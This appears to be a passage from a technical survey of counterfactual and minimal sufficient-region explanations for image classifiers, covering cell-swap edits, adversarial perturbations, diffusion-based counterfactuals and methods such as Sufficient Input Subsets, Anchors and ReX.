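The pieces are cells of a feature map, not pixels. Goyal and colleagues split the network in two after its last convolutional layer. The first part turns an image into a grid of cells. Each cell is a list of numbers describing what the network detected around that position. The second part turns the grid into class scores. Their bird classifier, a VGG-16 network, has a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers in each cell.

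If A is the grid of the query image and B the grid of the second image, the edited grid is

A* = m ∘ A + (1 − m) ∘ PB.

The mask m is 1 for every cell that stays and 0 for every cell that changes, and ∘ multiplies each cell by its mask value. P rearranges the cells of B, so any of them can go into any position. The minimum-edit problem is to choose m and P so that m has as few zeros as possible while the second part of the network labels A* as c′.

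There are far too many combinations of swaps to test them all, so Goyal and colleagues use a loop:

1. Put each cell of B in the place of each cell of A, one swap at a time, and run the second part of the network on every result. For the birds this takes up to 49 × 49 = 2,401 runs.
2. Keep the swap that gives c′ the highest probability.
3. Stop if the label is now c′. Otherwise repeat with the remaining cells.

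The search tests every possible single swap in each round and keeps the best one. It is greedy because it never undoes a swap and tests two swaps together only if one of them was chosen in an earlier round. The number of swaps it reports is therefore an upper limit on the minimum needed to change the predicted class.

A bird image typically needs five to seven rounds, or very roughly 13,000 to 18,000 runs. This took less than two seconds per image in 2019, because only the last layers have to run again. Goyal and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, which allows fractional swaps and improves them by gradient descent. It found the same swap as the exhaustive step in 80% of cases.

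### Legs in place of a head

The first test used images divided into nine cells, one of which contained a circle, a square or a triangle. The classifier had to name the shape, so the correct swap was to replace the cell containing the shape with the cell containing a different shape in another image. The method found both cells every time. This is a useful but easy check on the procedure, because one cell contains all the evidence.

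The bird classifier distinguished 200 species with 79.4% accuracy. Changing its label took an average of 7.4 swaps (15% of the grid) when Goyal and colleagues chose the target species at random, and 5.3 swaps (11%) when they chose a similar-looking species. The example pictures of birds show only the first swap, which typically makes the target species more probable without changing the label.

The explanation depends partly on the choice of second photograph. When Goyal and colleagues replaced it with another photograph of the same species, the first swap changed the same cell of the query image 78% of the time. Agreement fell to 42% when they changed the target species. Lower agreement is desirable in that case, because the features that distinguish an auklet from a cormorant may not distinguish it from a gull. But in the first comparison only the second photograph changed, so it caused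 the disagreement in the other 22% of cases.

Nearly all the selected cells (97%) lay on the bird, and about three quarters of those in the query image were near an annotated body part such as the neck or a wing. But the two cells in a swap were near the same body part only 20% of the time. In one example, a bird's long legs replaced another bird's head. Goyal and colleagues take the results as a sign that the network has learned about body parts without being taught them. The cells' positions support this to some extent, but the swaps rarely exchanged matching parts. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) reran the method with differently chosen pairs of birds and found that only 8.3% of all swaps matched the same body part.

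A simple case shows why such mismatches are likely. Suppose that the second part of the network averages the 49 cells and computes a weighted sum, and that there are only two classes. Let e(a) be the evidence that cell a provides for the target class over the original one. Replacing cell a with cell b then changes the total by (e(b) − e(a))/49. The best swap removes the query cell with the lowest e and inserts the second image's cell with the highest e, wherever these are in the two birds. They could easily be the head of one bird and the legs of the other. VGG-16 has a more complicated second part, but the search doesn't reward matching body parts there either.

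### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people learn. In each session, a participant practised distinguishing two species on nine photographs and then classified five more from memory. After a wrong answer during practice, some participants saw the regions chosen by the swap method. Others saw a heat map from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients and inner activations, or were told only that their answer was wrong.

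Participants who saw the swap regions scored 78.77% in the final test, compared with 74.29% for Grad-CAM and 71.09% for no explanation. The study had only 26 participants, all graduate students of machine learning. The advantage over no explanation reached a confidence level of 87%, below the usual 95%. The advantage over Grad-CAM reached 51%, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about half the time even if the two methods were equally good. Goyal and colleagues say that this comparison needs further study.

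In a larger study by Vandenhende and colleagues, 25 paid participants worked through 155 pairs of species. They scored 76.7% with Goyal and colleagues' explanations and 80.5% with a version that favours swaps between matching body parts. On pairs selected because the new version matched parts better, the scores were 64.3% and 82.1%. This selection deliberately exaggerates the difference, but the result suggests that learners benefit from comparing matching body parts, such as wings.

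Neither study tests whether the explanations are faithful. A student can learn to recognise a species from its beak even if the classifier relies on its feathers.

### "Faithful by design"

Goyal and colleagues call their method "faithful by design". They contrast their method, in which the network under study evaluates every swap, with an earlier approach in which a separately trained model generates the explanation. Vandenhende and colleagues use the same phrase for the whole family of methods.

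The edit claim is true by design, so anyone who repeats the swaps will get the new label. But the swaps change a grid inside the network, and there may be no photograph that the first part of the network would turn into the edited grid. Each cell in a late layer responds to a wide area of the image, so changing the auklet's beak in the photograph would alter many cells, while a swap alters one. The composite pictures that Goyal and colleagues print, with a piece of one bird pasted onto another, only illustrate the swap.

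The swaps do not show that the classifier would have labelled this auklet a cormorant if the bird itself had had a cormorant's beak, although most readers will conclude that they do. For the bird with legs in place of its head, it is hard even to say what real-world change the edit would correspond to.

Swapping cells supports the claim about computation slightly better than editing pixels does, because a swap intervenes inside the network and shows how the later layers respond to particular cells. Two networks can give identical outputs for every image but have different grids, and the method can then give different explanations for them. However, it does not show how the earlier layers produced the cells.

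Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, add that the search selects whatever content works, so it remains unclear why a swap succeeds. This objection is weak for the averaging network above, because the removed cell is the one that most favours the original class over the target. The objection does hold for a network with more layers after the swap, where a cell's effect depends on all the others.

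### Adversarial examples

Searching for the smallest change to the pixels would seem more direct than borrowing cells from another photograph. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, start from a formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. It looks for the image x′ that minimises

r(x, x′) + λ · ℓ(x′, c′),

where r is the distance from the original image x, ℓ is large when the classifier gives the target class c′ a low probability, and λ sets the balance between the two. If r simply adds up differences between pixels, the usual result is an adversarial example: an image with a new label that looks exactly like the original to a person.

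The smallest edit that flips the label of a bird picture usually doesn't visibly change the bird. Elliott, Law and Russell explain why in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose these range from 0 to 1 and a linear classifier gives them weights with an average size of 0.01. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, can then move the score by about 5.9, while changing a single number across its whole range moves it by only about 0.01. In deep networks, the effect of a small change can also grow exponentially from layer to layer.

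An adversarial example correctly identifies an edit that changes the predicted class, so one could argue that it is a good explanation of a bad classifier. Kelly and colleagues come close to this view. They want to audit medical classifiers, and they think an audit should expose small changes that have nothing to do with disease but produce the label "diseased". This is reasonable for testing how fragile a classifier is. But ordinary classifiers have such weaknesses around almost every image, so finding an invisible edit does little to explain why a particular image got its label.

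Requiring the edited image to look realistic is not enough either, because an adversarial example already looks like a photograph. Zaher and colleagues point out that image generators can produce adversarial examples too. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that a generator trained with a penalty for differing from the original image learned to add invisible noise that changed the label.

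### Restricting the edits

Elliott and colleagues keep the search over pixels but change the measure of distance. They minimise

(M(x′) − T)² + λ₁ · Σ ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ₂ · ‖x′ − x‖².

M is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so the predicted class changes when M falls below zero. T is a target value below zero, and C_l is the output of layer l of the classifier. The middle term, known as a perceptual loss, penalises large changes in the chosen layers, which adversarial examples rely on for their effect.

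The resulting changes concentrate on the object but are still invisible, so Elliott and colleagues display the size of the change at each pixel as a heat map. In a picture of a lawnmower, the map also marked the legs of the person behind the mower, which they count as a localisation error. The map may equally be correct, since a classifier can learn to associate legs with lawnmowers.

Zaher and colleagues object to measuring distance in the layers of an ordinary classifier, because the measure inherits the classifier's weaknesses. They instead use layers of separate networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Their search starts from a real image of the target class rather than from the original. They use a generator to build a smooth series of images between the two, then repeatedly pull the target end of the series back towards the original while keeping the target label. Starting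 from a real member of the target class makes the search less likely to stop at the nearest adversarial example.

Vandenhende and colleagues restrict the swaps instead. A second network, trained without labels, estimates how likely two cells are to show the same body part, and the search maximises

log(probability of c′) + 0.4 · log(probability that the parts match).

They also let the search draw on several photographs of the target species. Together these changes raised the share of swaps between matching parts from 8.3% to 35.3% and lowered the average number of swaps from 5.5 to 3.9. The reduction came entirely from the additional photographs, because with one photograph the preference for matching parts raised the number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8. So the swaps that make most sense to people are not the ones that change this classifier's label in the fewest swaps. Vandenhende and colleagues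 argue that the explanations remain faithful because the second network does not affect the classifier's predictions, though it does affect which of many true claims about edits the reader sees.

### Generating the edited image

Most recent methods use a generator, a model that has learned to produce realistic images. Many use a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. To edit a photograph, the method adds some noise and then removes it step by step, changing the image slightly at each step to raise its score for the target class.

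*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shortens this process. It mixes the photograph with noise once, in a ratio of 60 to 40, and then improves the mixture at that fixed noise level in at most 15 rounds. In each round, a generator predicts a clean image, and the classifier's gradients show which pixels to change and in which direction. The search stops as soon as the probability of the target class reaches 0.85. A few months later, *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) moved the search to a compressed representation of the image, so each step requires less computation.

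The table compares these two methods with four others on celebrity portraits, where the task is to flip a classifier's label between "smiling" and "not smiling". FID compares the edited images as a group with real ones, using another network's features. The last column counts changes in attributes other than the smile, such as hair colour or age.

| Method | Flip rate (%) | FID (lower is closer) | Face similarity (higher is closer) | Other attributes changed |
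|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (2022) | 97.0 | 18.1 | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| ACE (2023) | 95.0 | 3.21 | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| RCSB (2025) | 98.9 | 3.04 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 99.4 | 2.51 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| FiRe (2026) | 99.9 | 1.98 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| CLEAR (2026) | 99.6 | 2.18 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

Flipping a smile is now nearly solved, but turning sorrel horses into zebras and back is harder. DiME never succeeded and this version of ACE succeeded in 47% of cases, while RCSB reached 94.7%, MaskDiME 99.7% and CLEAR 99.9%. No method is best on every measure. RCSB's horse and zebra images had a much better FID than CLEAR's (8.0 against 24.3), but CLEAR's stayed more similar to the originals (0.96 against 0.88, where higher means more similar).

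*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a paper on explaining deepfake detectors, notes that a perfect closeness score would mean that the method had made no edit at all. Any method can also improve its closeness by editing less aggressively, but its edits then have a weaker effect on the classifier. When Zeng and colleagues switched off early stopping in FiRe, the flip rate stayed at 99.9%, but the FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47. A fair comparison would therefore plot the whole trade-off between closeness and effect on the classifier for each method, instead of a single point.

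A high flip rate can also be uninformative. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) points out that many methods flip a "smiling" label by adding or removing a smile. This explanation is correct but gives little insight into the classifier's weaknesses.

### How much of the change comes from the generator

Kelly and colleagues object that generative methods explain one black box with another. The classifier under study assigns the final image a new label, but the change the reader sees also depends on what the generator can produce and where the method allows edits.

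FiRe and CLEAR both limit where changes can appear. For smiles, they select the 5% of pixels to which the target class responds most strongly, keep only the largest connected patch of these, and enlarge it slightly. Everything outside the patch comes from the original photograph, so an edit confined to the area around the mouth does not show that the classifier ignores the rest of the face. The methods also cannot show an edit in two separate places. If the head and wing in the four-patch image did not touch, neither method could display the flipping edit {1, 3}.

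The generator also influences the change inside the patch. At each step, CLEAR compares the direction of the classifier's gradient with the direction in which the generator is moving the image. If they conflict, CLEAR weakens the part of the gradient that opposes the generator. When Zeng and colleagues tested this on smiles, using the full gradient flipped 99.7% of labels and changed 2.16 other attributes on average. Removing the opposing part entirely flipped 95.6% and changed 1.63, while weakening it, as CLEAR does, flipped 99.6% and changed 1.30. CLEAR's images are therefore cleaner, but they show what the classifier responds to only to the extent that the generator allows.

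A generator trained without the classifier may also leave out subtle features that the classifier depends on, as *Explaining in Style* (2021) warns. The paper therefore uses the classifier to guide the generator's training. Chowdhury and colleagues go further and calculate the edit from the classifier itself. The boundary between two classes is flat in the classifier's last layer, so they can find the shortest way across it without searching. They still need a trained generator to turn the resulting list of numbers into a picture.

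Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, devised a test for edits that change the predicted class by exploiting quirks of one network. They train a copy of the classifier, starting from different weights, to imitate its outputs, and check whether the edited image flips the copy's prediction too. In one experiment, they added a copyright tag to photographs so that it correlated with smiling, which gave the classifier a shortcut. DiME flipped the classifier's prediction in 88.5% of cases, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the copy. For their own method, SCE, the figures were 94.0% and 100%.

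This test favours SCE, which searches for its edits on a smoothed copy of the classifier. An edit that changes the original network's prediction but not the second network's still shows how the original behaves. The failure to transfer only suggests that the edit exploits a peculiarity of the original network's weights rather than something both networks learned from the data.

One way to avoid using a generator is to take pixel values from real images. For a scan labelled "healthy", Kelly and colleagues find the most similar scan labelled "diseased" and take the pixel values from a small region that is enough for the classifier to give that label. They then shift the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards these values until its label changes. On brain scans, this succeeded 85% of the time within a certain distance, more often than the generative methods did. The images from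 one generator all resembled each other, which suggests that it had learned a single transformation that worked for every scan. Kelly and colleagues' edits still depend on more than the classifier, because in the experiments the rectangle's position came from the other patient's scan.

The best evidence that these images can reveal something about a classifier comes from using them to repair it. In the copyright-tag experiment, Bender and colleagues showed the edited images to a simulated user who knew which features were relevant, then retrained the classifier on the user's corrections. They tested it on images where the tag was no longer correlated with smiling. Retraining with SCE's images removed 69.6% of the errors, compared with 37.8% for ACE's and 3.0% for DiME's. The flip rate was a poor guide to how useful the images were, since DiME's was far higher than ACE's (88.5% against 34.0%).

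*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes an image along one direction at a time, taken from a ready-made dictionary of 6,144 visual concepts, and keeps the directions that flip the real classifier's prediction. The method found a shortcut that nobody had planted in a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. Forty edits along a direction automatically named "tracks" flipped the label. The name was misleading, because the pictures showed that the direction stood for a central view down a receding track rather than for rails in general. Retraining the classifier to ignore this feature raised the average accuracy across images with and without it from 96.4% to 97.2%. The search could find the shortcut only because the dictionary contained a direction for it.

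## Finding a small region that keeps the prediction

One can also explain a label by removing as much of the image as possible while the classifier still gives that label, instead of changing as little as possible until it doesn't. If a classifier still gives the label "peacock" when only the bird's head and neck are visible on a grey background, the head and neck are enough for that label. Researchers look for small regions because the whole image is always enough and so doesn't help explain the label.

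### Three meanings of "enough"

A sufficient region is a set of features that keeps the prediction when an edit changes everything else in a stated way. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, sort existing methods by what they do outside the region S:

- With a fixed fill z, the edited image (x_S; z_rest) must have the same predicted class as the original x.
- With a random fill, the values outside S come from a stated probability distribution, and the predicted class must stay the same with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
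- With a range of values, the predicted class must stay the same for every image that agrees with x inside S and differs from it by at most ε elsewhere.

Checking a region takes one run if the fill is fixed and a sample of runs if it is random. If the fill can take any value in a range, there are too many images to run, so testers either search for values that change the label or try to prove that none exist.

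In the four-patch image, {3} (the head) and {1, 2} (the wing and tail) are the subset-minimal sufficient regions when the fill hides all other patches. Both stay sufficient whichever other patches are visible, because revealing a patch never removes the label in this example. The answer can change with a random fill that leaves each patch outside the region visible half the time. The wing alone then keeps the label with probability 3/4, which was also its RISE score, so it is a sufficient region by itself when δ = 0.3. When δ = 0.4, even the empty region is sufficient, since ten of the 16 versions of the image get the label "bird".

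A flipping edit must hide at least part of every sufficient region, because the label stays if the head is visible or if the wing and the tail are both visible. The edit must therefore hide patch 3 and at least one of patches 1 and 2. The subset-minimal edits that do this are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the same two found earlier.

This rule can fail in real photographs when the fill is fixed. Suppose a classifier gives the label "dog" to a picture of a dog beside a cat, and the dog's head on plain grey is enough for that label. Hiding only the dog's body might change the label to "cat", although the head remains visible. The rule always holds for a range of values, because if no edit within the range can change the label while S stays fixed, any edit within the range that does change the label must change part of S.

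### Removing pixels one at a time

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, start from the complete image and take features away. Their method, Sufficient Input Subsets, looks for regions whose score is at least a chosen threshold τ when each removed feature has its average value in the data:

1. Try removing each remaining feature, and permanently remove the one whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until nothing is left.
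2. Put the features back in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The restored features form the region.
3. Cover this region and start again with the rest of the image. Stop when the rest scores below τ.

Step 1 runs to the end because the score can fall below τ and later rise above it again.

In the four-patch image with τ = 1, the first choice is a tie, since the image keeps its label when any one patch is removed. If the method breaks ties by removing the patch with the lowest number, it removes patches 1, 2 and 4, so the first region is {3}. It then covers patch 3 and starts again. It removes patch 4, the sky, first and needs both remaining patches to reach the threshold, so the second region is {1, 2}. The method then stops because only the sky is left.

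Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from such a region takes the score below τ. A smaller region may exist, because the search is greedy. The method also misses regions that overlap one it has already found. Suppose the label "bird" required any two of patches 1, 2 and 3. There would be three subset-minimal regions, but after finding {1, 2} the method would cover those patches, and patch 3 alone would not be enough.

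Carter and colleagues keep the regions separate so that there are few of them and the search stays feasible. They also argue that the values responsible for the decision must lie within the regions found, because covering all these regions changes the decision. The two-out-of-three classifier is a counterexample, because patch 3 lies outside the region found but plays the same role as patches 1 and 2.

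Finding the first region by removing pixels one at a time takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 runs of the network for a 32 by 32 pixel image, and about 1.26 billion for a 224 by 224 pixel image. A later version, Batched Gradient SIS, uses the network's gradient to rank all the pixels at once and removes many at a time. Its regions are still sufficient but may be larger.

### Searching with larger pieces

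Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, looks for rules of the form "if these features are present, the label stays the same". It uses a random fill and accepts a rule that holds with high enough probability. In the four-patch image, requiring a probability of 0.95 gives {3} or {1, 2}, while requiring 0.7 would also allow the wing alone. Anchors estimates the probability that a rule holds from random images. With 100 images and a true value of 0.95, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.02.

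Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and replace everything outside a candidate region with zeros or a strong blur. They accept a region if the probability of the original label is at least 90% of its value for the whole image and no smaller part of the region achieves this. At each step, their beam search extends every candidate region by one patch, trying the 15 unused patches that a heat map ranks highest, and keeps the best 3 or 15 results. Unlike a greedy search, it can keep a region that is second best at first but later turns out well. They also try an exhaustive search over sets of fewer than ten patches drawn from the heat map's top ten. This search covers at most 1,022 sets and excludes the other 39 patches.

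On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, beam search found a region of ten patches or fewer, at most a fifth of the picture, for about 80% of the 50,000 validation images. Grad-CAM heat maps led to regions this small for only about half.

Chockler and colleagues' tool, ReX, does not require a grid. They define an explanation as a subset-minimal set of pixels that gets the original label when a fixed masking value covers the rest. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation contains it. In the four-patch image, the head has responsibility 1, the wing and tail have 1/2 each, and the sky has 0.

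Computing these values exactly is infeasible for a photograph, so ReX approximates them. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and tests the 14 combinations of some but not all of them. When a combination keeps the label, ReX cuts each of its rectangles into four again, and continues until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels. It repeats this from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

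The last step only adds pixels, so it can keep unnecessary ones. If random variation put the wing first and the head second, ReX would return {1, 3}, although the head alone is enough. Its regions are still small, averaging 3.3% of the image for a ResNet50 and 16.9% for a vision transformer on ImageNet. When Chockler and colleagues instead added pixels in the order given by LIME or RISE, the ResNet50 regions averaged 6.5% with LIME and 10.3% with RISE.

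ReX and the beam search use different rules to decide whether a region keeps the prediction. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object that a region can pass Shitole and colleagues' threshold while another class has a higher score. With the 90% threshold, this can happen only if the classifier was unsure about the whole image. If the predicted class has a probability above 0.56 on the whole image, it has more than 0.5 on any region that passes, so no other class can be ahead. But if it starts at 0.3, a region passes at 0.27, even if another class is at 0.6. ReX requires only that the predicted class score higher than every other class, so a region can pass even when that class has a very low probability.

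### Several regions for one image

Shitole and colleagues counted how many different regions the beam search found per image. With the wider beam, the average was 1.87 if the regions could not share any patches and 4.51 if two regions could share one patch. They conclude that a single heat map is an incomplete explanation of many decisions.

Their breakdown by image is hard to reconcile with these averages. With no overlap allowed, 79% of images had one region, 15% had two, 2% had three and 1% had four, which would make the average about 1.2 unless the few remaining images had dozens each. The breakdown supports the more modest conclusion that at least 18% of images had several regions without overlap, and at least 31% had several when one shared patch was allowed. These are minimums because the search can miss regions. Widening the beam from 3 candidates to 15 raised the higher average from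 4.18 to 4.51. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same search to irregular segments and also finds images with several regions.

Finding more than one region can reveal a fault that a single region would not show. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening examined a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet50 labelled "racket". Two of the regions they found included part of the racket, and the model gave each the same label with a probability of about 0.23. A third region showed part of the player's shorts, and the model labelled it "racket" with a probability of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two regions would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

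An image can have more than one sufficient region, so "the features that drove the prediction" may not refer to a single set. In the four-patch image, the head would have been enough, and so would the wing and tail together. These regions have no patch in common, so no single patch was necessary. The two programs described earlier have the same sufficient regions, although they read different patches of the original image. A sufficient region therefore shows only that its features would have been enough with this fill, not that the classifier used them.

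Shitole and colleagues display several regions in one diagram called a structured attention graph. Each region is at the top of a branch, and every step down removes one patch and shows the new probability. In a study, 100 participants judged which of two partly covered images the classifier would label more confidently. Those who saw the graph were right significantly more often than those who saw a heat map.

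### Comparing regions across models

If small regions show what a classifier needs, comparing them might show how classifiers differ. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 models from five families, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average region ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt network to 25% for an Inception network. For EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, the average was 5.4%.

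Kelly and colleagues suggest that such small regions may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned peculiarities of its training data. They also point out that with a small region, the model must recognise an object in an image that is almost entirely fill. Region size therefore partly measures how well a model handles that fill, and a different fill might change how the models rank.

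The regions also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical regions. It averaged 0.14 to 0.30 between the best models of different families. Differences in size explain some of the low scores. The average region covered 5.4% of the image for EVA Giant and 23% for Inception V4, and two regions of those sizes cannot score above 0.38 even if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger.

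A bigger complication is that an image can have several regions that each keep the prediction. Kelly and colleagues compared only the region that ReX ranked highest for each model. Two models could both keep their prediction from either the head alone or the wing and tail together, yet appear to disagree because ReX ranked the head highest for one and the wing and tail highest for the other.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, tried to separate differences between models from the randomness of the search. Their method, SEAMS, adjusts a mask in 2,000 small steps and fills the rest of the image with a mixture of blur and a distorted copy of it. They ran it five times on each of two networks, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, and measured the overlap between two masks as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered. The overlap was 0.52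 to 0.62 between runs on the same network and 0.12 to 0.13 between masks for different networks.

Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on different evidence. The result makes random variation an unlikely explanation, but SEAMS normally starts from the same uniform mask, so repeated runs may settle on the same region even when others would also suffice. Showing that a region is sufficient for one network but not the other requires running both networks on it.

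### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues applied Sufficient Input Subsets to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They kept the 5% of pixels that the method removes last, about 51 per image, and set the rest to zero. The resulting images look like scattered dots. Four people who tried to name the class were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for complete images.

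The networks did almost as well with 5% of an image's pixels as with the whole image. A ResNet18 trained on complete images classified 95.2% of complete test images correctly and 94.8% of the reduced ones. On average, it was slightly more confident about the reduced images. When the 5% was chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 10%. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of about 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and many of these lay along the image borders. In a picture of a pizza, they traced the plate and table rather than the pizza.

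Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier predicts a class with high confidence from pixels that mean nothing to people. To test whether these pixels carry real information, they trained new networks on only the reduced images.

| Images used for training and testing | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by backward removal | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
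| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

An Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels of ImageNet photographs reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for complete photographs. Carter and colleagues conclude that the small regions contain real statistical patterns in the datasets, which a network can learn instead of what the objects look like. If so, the explanation is faithful and the model is at fault. They warn that a method designed to return sensible-looking regions would hide the fault.

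The retraining test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that had seen the whole photograph chose the pixels. For example, a selection rule could keep one pixel in the top left corner of every image the first network labels "bird" and one in the top right corner of every image it labels "cat". A new network could then learn to tell these images apart perfectly from the pixels' positions, even if their colours were useless. Carter and colleagues chose pixels according to the predicted class rather than the true one, so the selection could not reveal the right answer where the first network was wrong, but it could still reveal that network's prediction. The new networks roughly matched the first network's accuracy, and copying its predictions would have been enough to do that.

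Random selection cannot pass on a prediction in this way, so the 50% to 54% accuracy in the bottom row is better evidence of how much information a few scattered pixels contain. This accuracy is well above chance but far below the accuracy with chosen pixels.

Other results suggest that the search shapes the regions. Pixels chosen for one ResNet18 gave 94.8% accuracy on that network but 25.8% on a second ResNet18 trained from a different random start. For ResNet20, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom border, which Carter and colleagues traced to the way their search broke ties. The gradient version of the search chose pixels elsewhere. Carter and colleagues argue that each region is sufficient wherever it lies, because every region passed the test on the model.

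This reply is correct for the edit claim. The networks give confident labels to almost empty images, and a good classifier should not. But the search chose these pixels because they kept the score high after it removed the others, so they may not be the ones that matter when the whole photograph is visible. The pizza example shows that Inception v3 can predict "pizza" from a plate and table alone, but not whether it ignores the pizza when one is visible.

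Carter and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by randomly removing a fifth of the pixels during training and testing. The sufficient regions grew, and accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged photographs rose by five to six percentage points. This training makes a network less dependent on a few pixels, but it also adapts the network to images with missing pixels, and either or both effects could explain the larger regions.

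The evidence conflicts on whether a larger or a smaller region signals a mistake. Carter and colleagues found larger regions for correctly classified CIFAR-10 images than for misclassified ones. On ImageNet, Kelly and colleagues found that regions for wrong predictions were larger, by about 2.6% of the image area. The two groups used different images, networks and rules for accepting a region, so a size threshold that flags mistakes in one setting could flag correct predictions in another.

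### Training a classifier to report a region

Bassan and colleagues train the classifier itself to produce a region along with each label. In sufficient subset training, the network first outputs a label and a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. Features with a number of at least 0.5 form the region. An edit then changes everything outside the region, and the network classifies the result. Training minimises

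L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card,

where L_pred penalises wrong labels, L_faith penalises a change of label after the edit, and L_card penalises large regions. The weights λ and ξ set the balance. Since the network meets partly edited images throughout training, they should confuse it less than they confuse an ordinary classifier.

The table compares this with three methods applied to ordinary classifiers. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. "Kept" is the average size of the region as a percentage of the image, and the other columns give the percentage of cases in which the label stayed the same. "Gradient search" is Bassan and colleagues' name for the method of Fong and Vedaldi.

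| Method | ImageNet: kept | ImageNet: attack | MNIST: kept | MNIST: attack | MNIST: random values | MNIST: black fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient Input Subsets | 0.15 | 77.32 | 2.35 | 98.08 | 90.72 | 46.1 |
| Anchors | 20.29 | 88.94 | 8.98 | 97.51 | 91.06 | 16.06 |
| Gradient search | 78.97 | 90.92 | 40.36 | 97.56 | 94.11 | 16.72 |
| Trained against attacks | 0.46 | 80.88 | 1.42 | 99.28 | 99.32 | 11.82 |
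| Trained with random values | – | – | 0.65 | 98.85 | 99.11 | 8.16 |
| Trained with black fill | – | – | 23.69 | 98.91 | 98.38 | 96.52 |

On ImageNet, Sufficient Input Subsets kept 0.15% of the input, about 75 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, and the label survived the attack in 77.32% of cases. The attack could change each value outside the region by at most 0.12, so most of the picture stayed recognisable, and the result does not show that 75 pixels were enough by themselves. The MNIST results also suggest this caution, since every method passed the attack test more than 97% of the time, whether it kept 1% of the image or 40%. Running the same attack with no protected region would show how much the regions contribute to these pass rates.

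Black fill is a much harder test because it erases everything outside the region. The network trained against attacks kept about 11 pixels of each digit. Its label stayed the same 99.28% of the time under attack but only 11.82% of the time under black fill. The network trained with black fill kept nearly a quarter of the image and did well in all three tests. Calling a region "99% sufficient" therefore doesn't tell the reader whether the classifier could recognise the digit from that region alone.

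The 46.1% for Sufficient Input Subsets is surprising, since the method checks every region with its own fill before returning it. The search probably used a different fill from the test, or a threshold low enough that another digit could score higher.

Once trained, the network produces a region in a fraction of a millisecond, while Sufficient Input Subsets took over four minutes per ImageNet photograph. But the training produces a new classifier, whose ImageNet accuracy was 4.7% lower than the ordinary classifier's. Its regions explain its own predictions, so they don't help explain a classifier that is already in use.

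## The number of possible edits and the limits of search

The four-patch image has only 16 versions, so anyone can run the classifier on all of them and list every flipping edit and every sufficient region. Each extra patch doubles the number of versions, and a real photograph has too many for any computer to test. A search can therefore test only some of the edits, and it may miss the best one.

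### Counting the edits

If each of n features can be kept or hidden, there are 2ⁿ masks. A 7 by 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ masks, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. An image cut into 64 segments has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that ran the classifier a million times per second would take about 18 years to test every mask of the grid and about 585,000 years for the segments. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 image is a separate feature, the number of masks has more than 15,000 digits.

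A search can be exhaustive over a smaller set of masks, but its result applies only to that set. For example, Shitole and colleagues' exhaustive search covers at most 1,022 of the roughly 2.6 billion regions of one to nine patches on a 7 by 7 grid, so a smaller sufficient region may be among those it left out.

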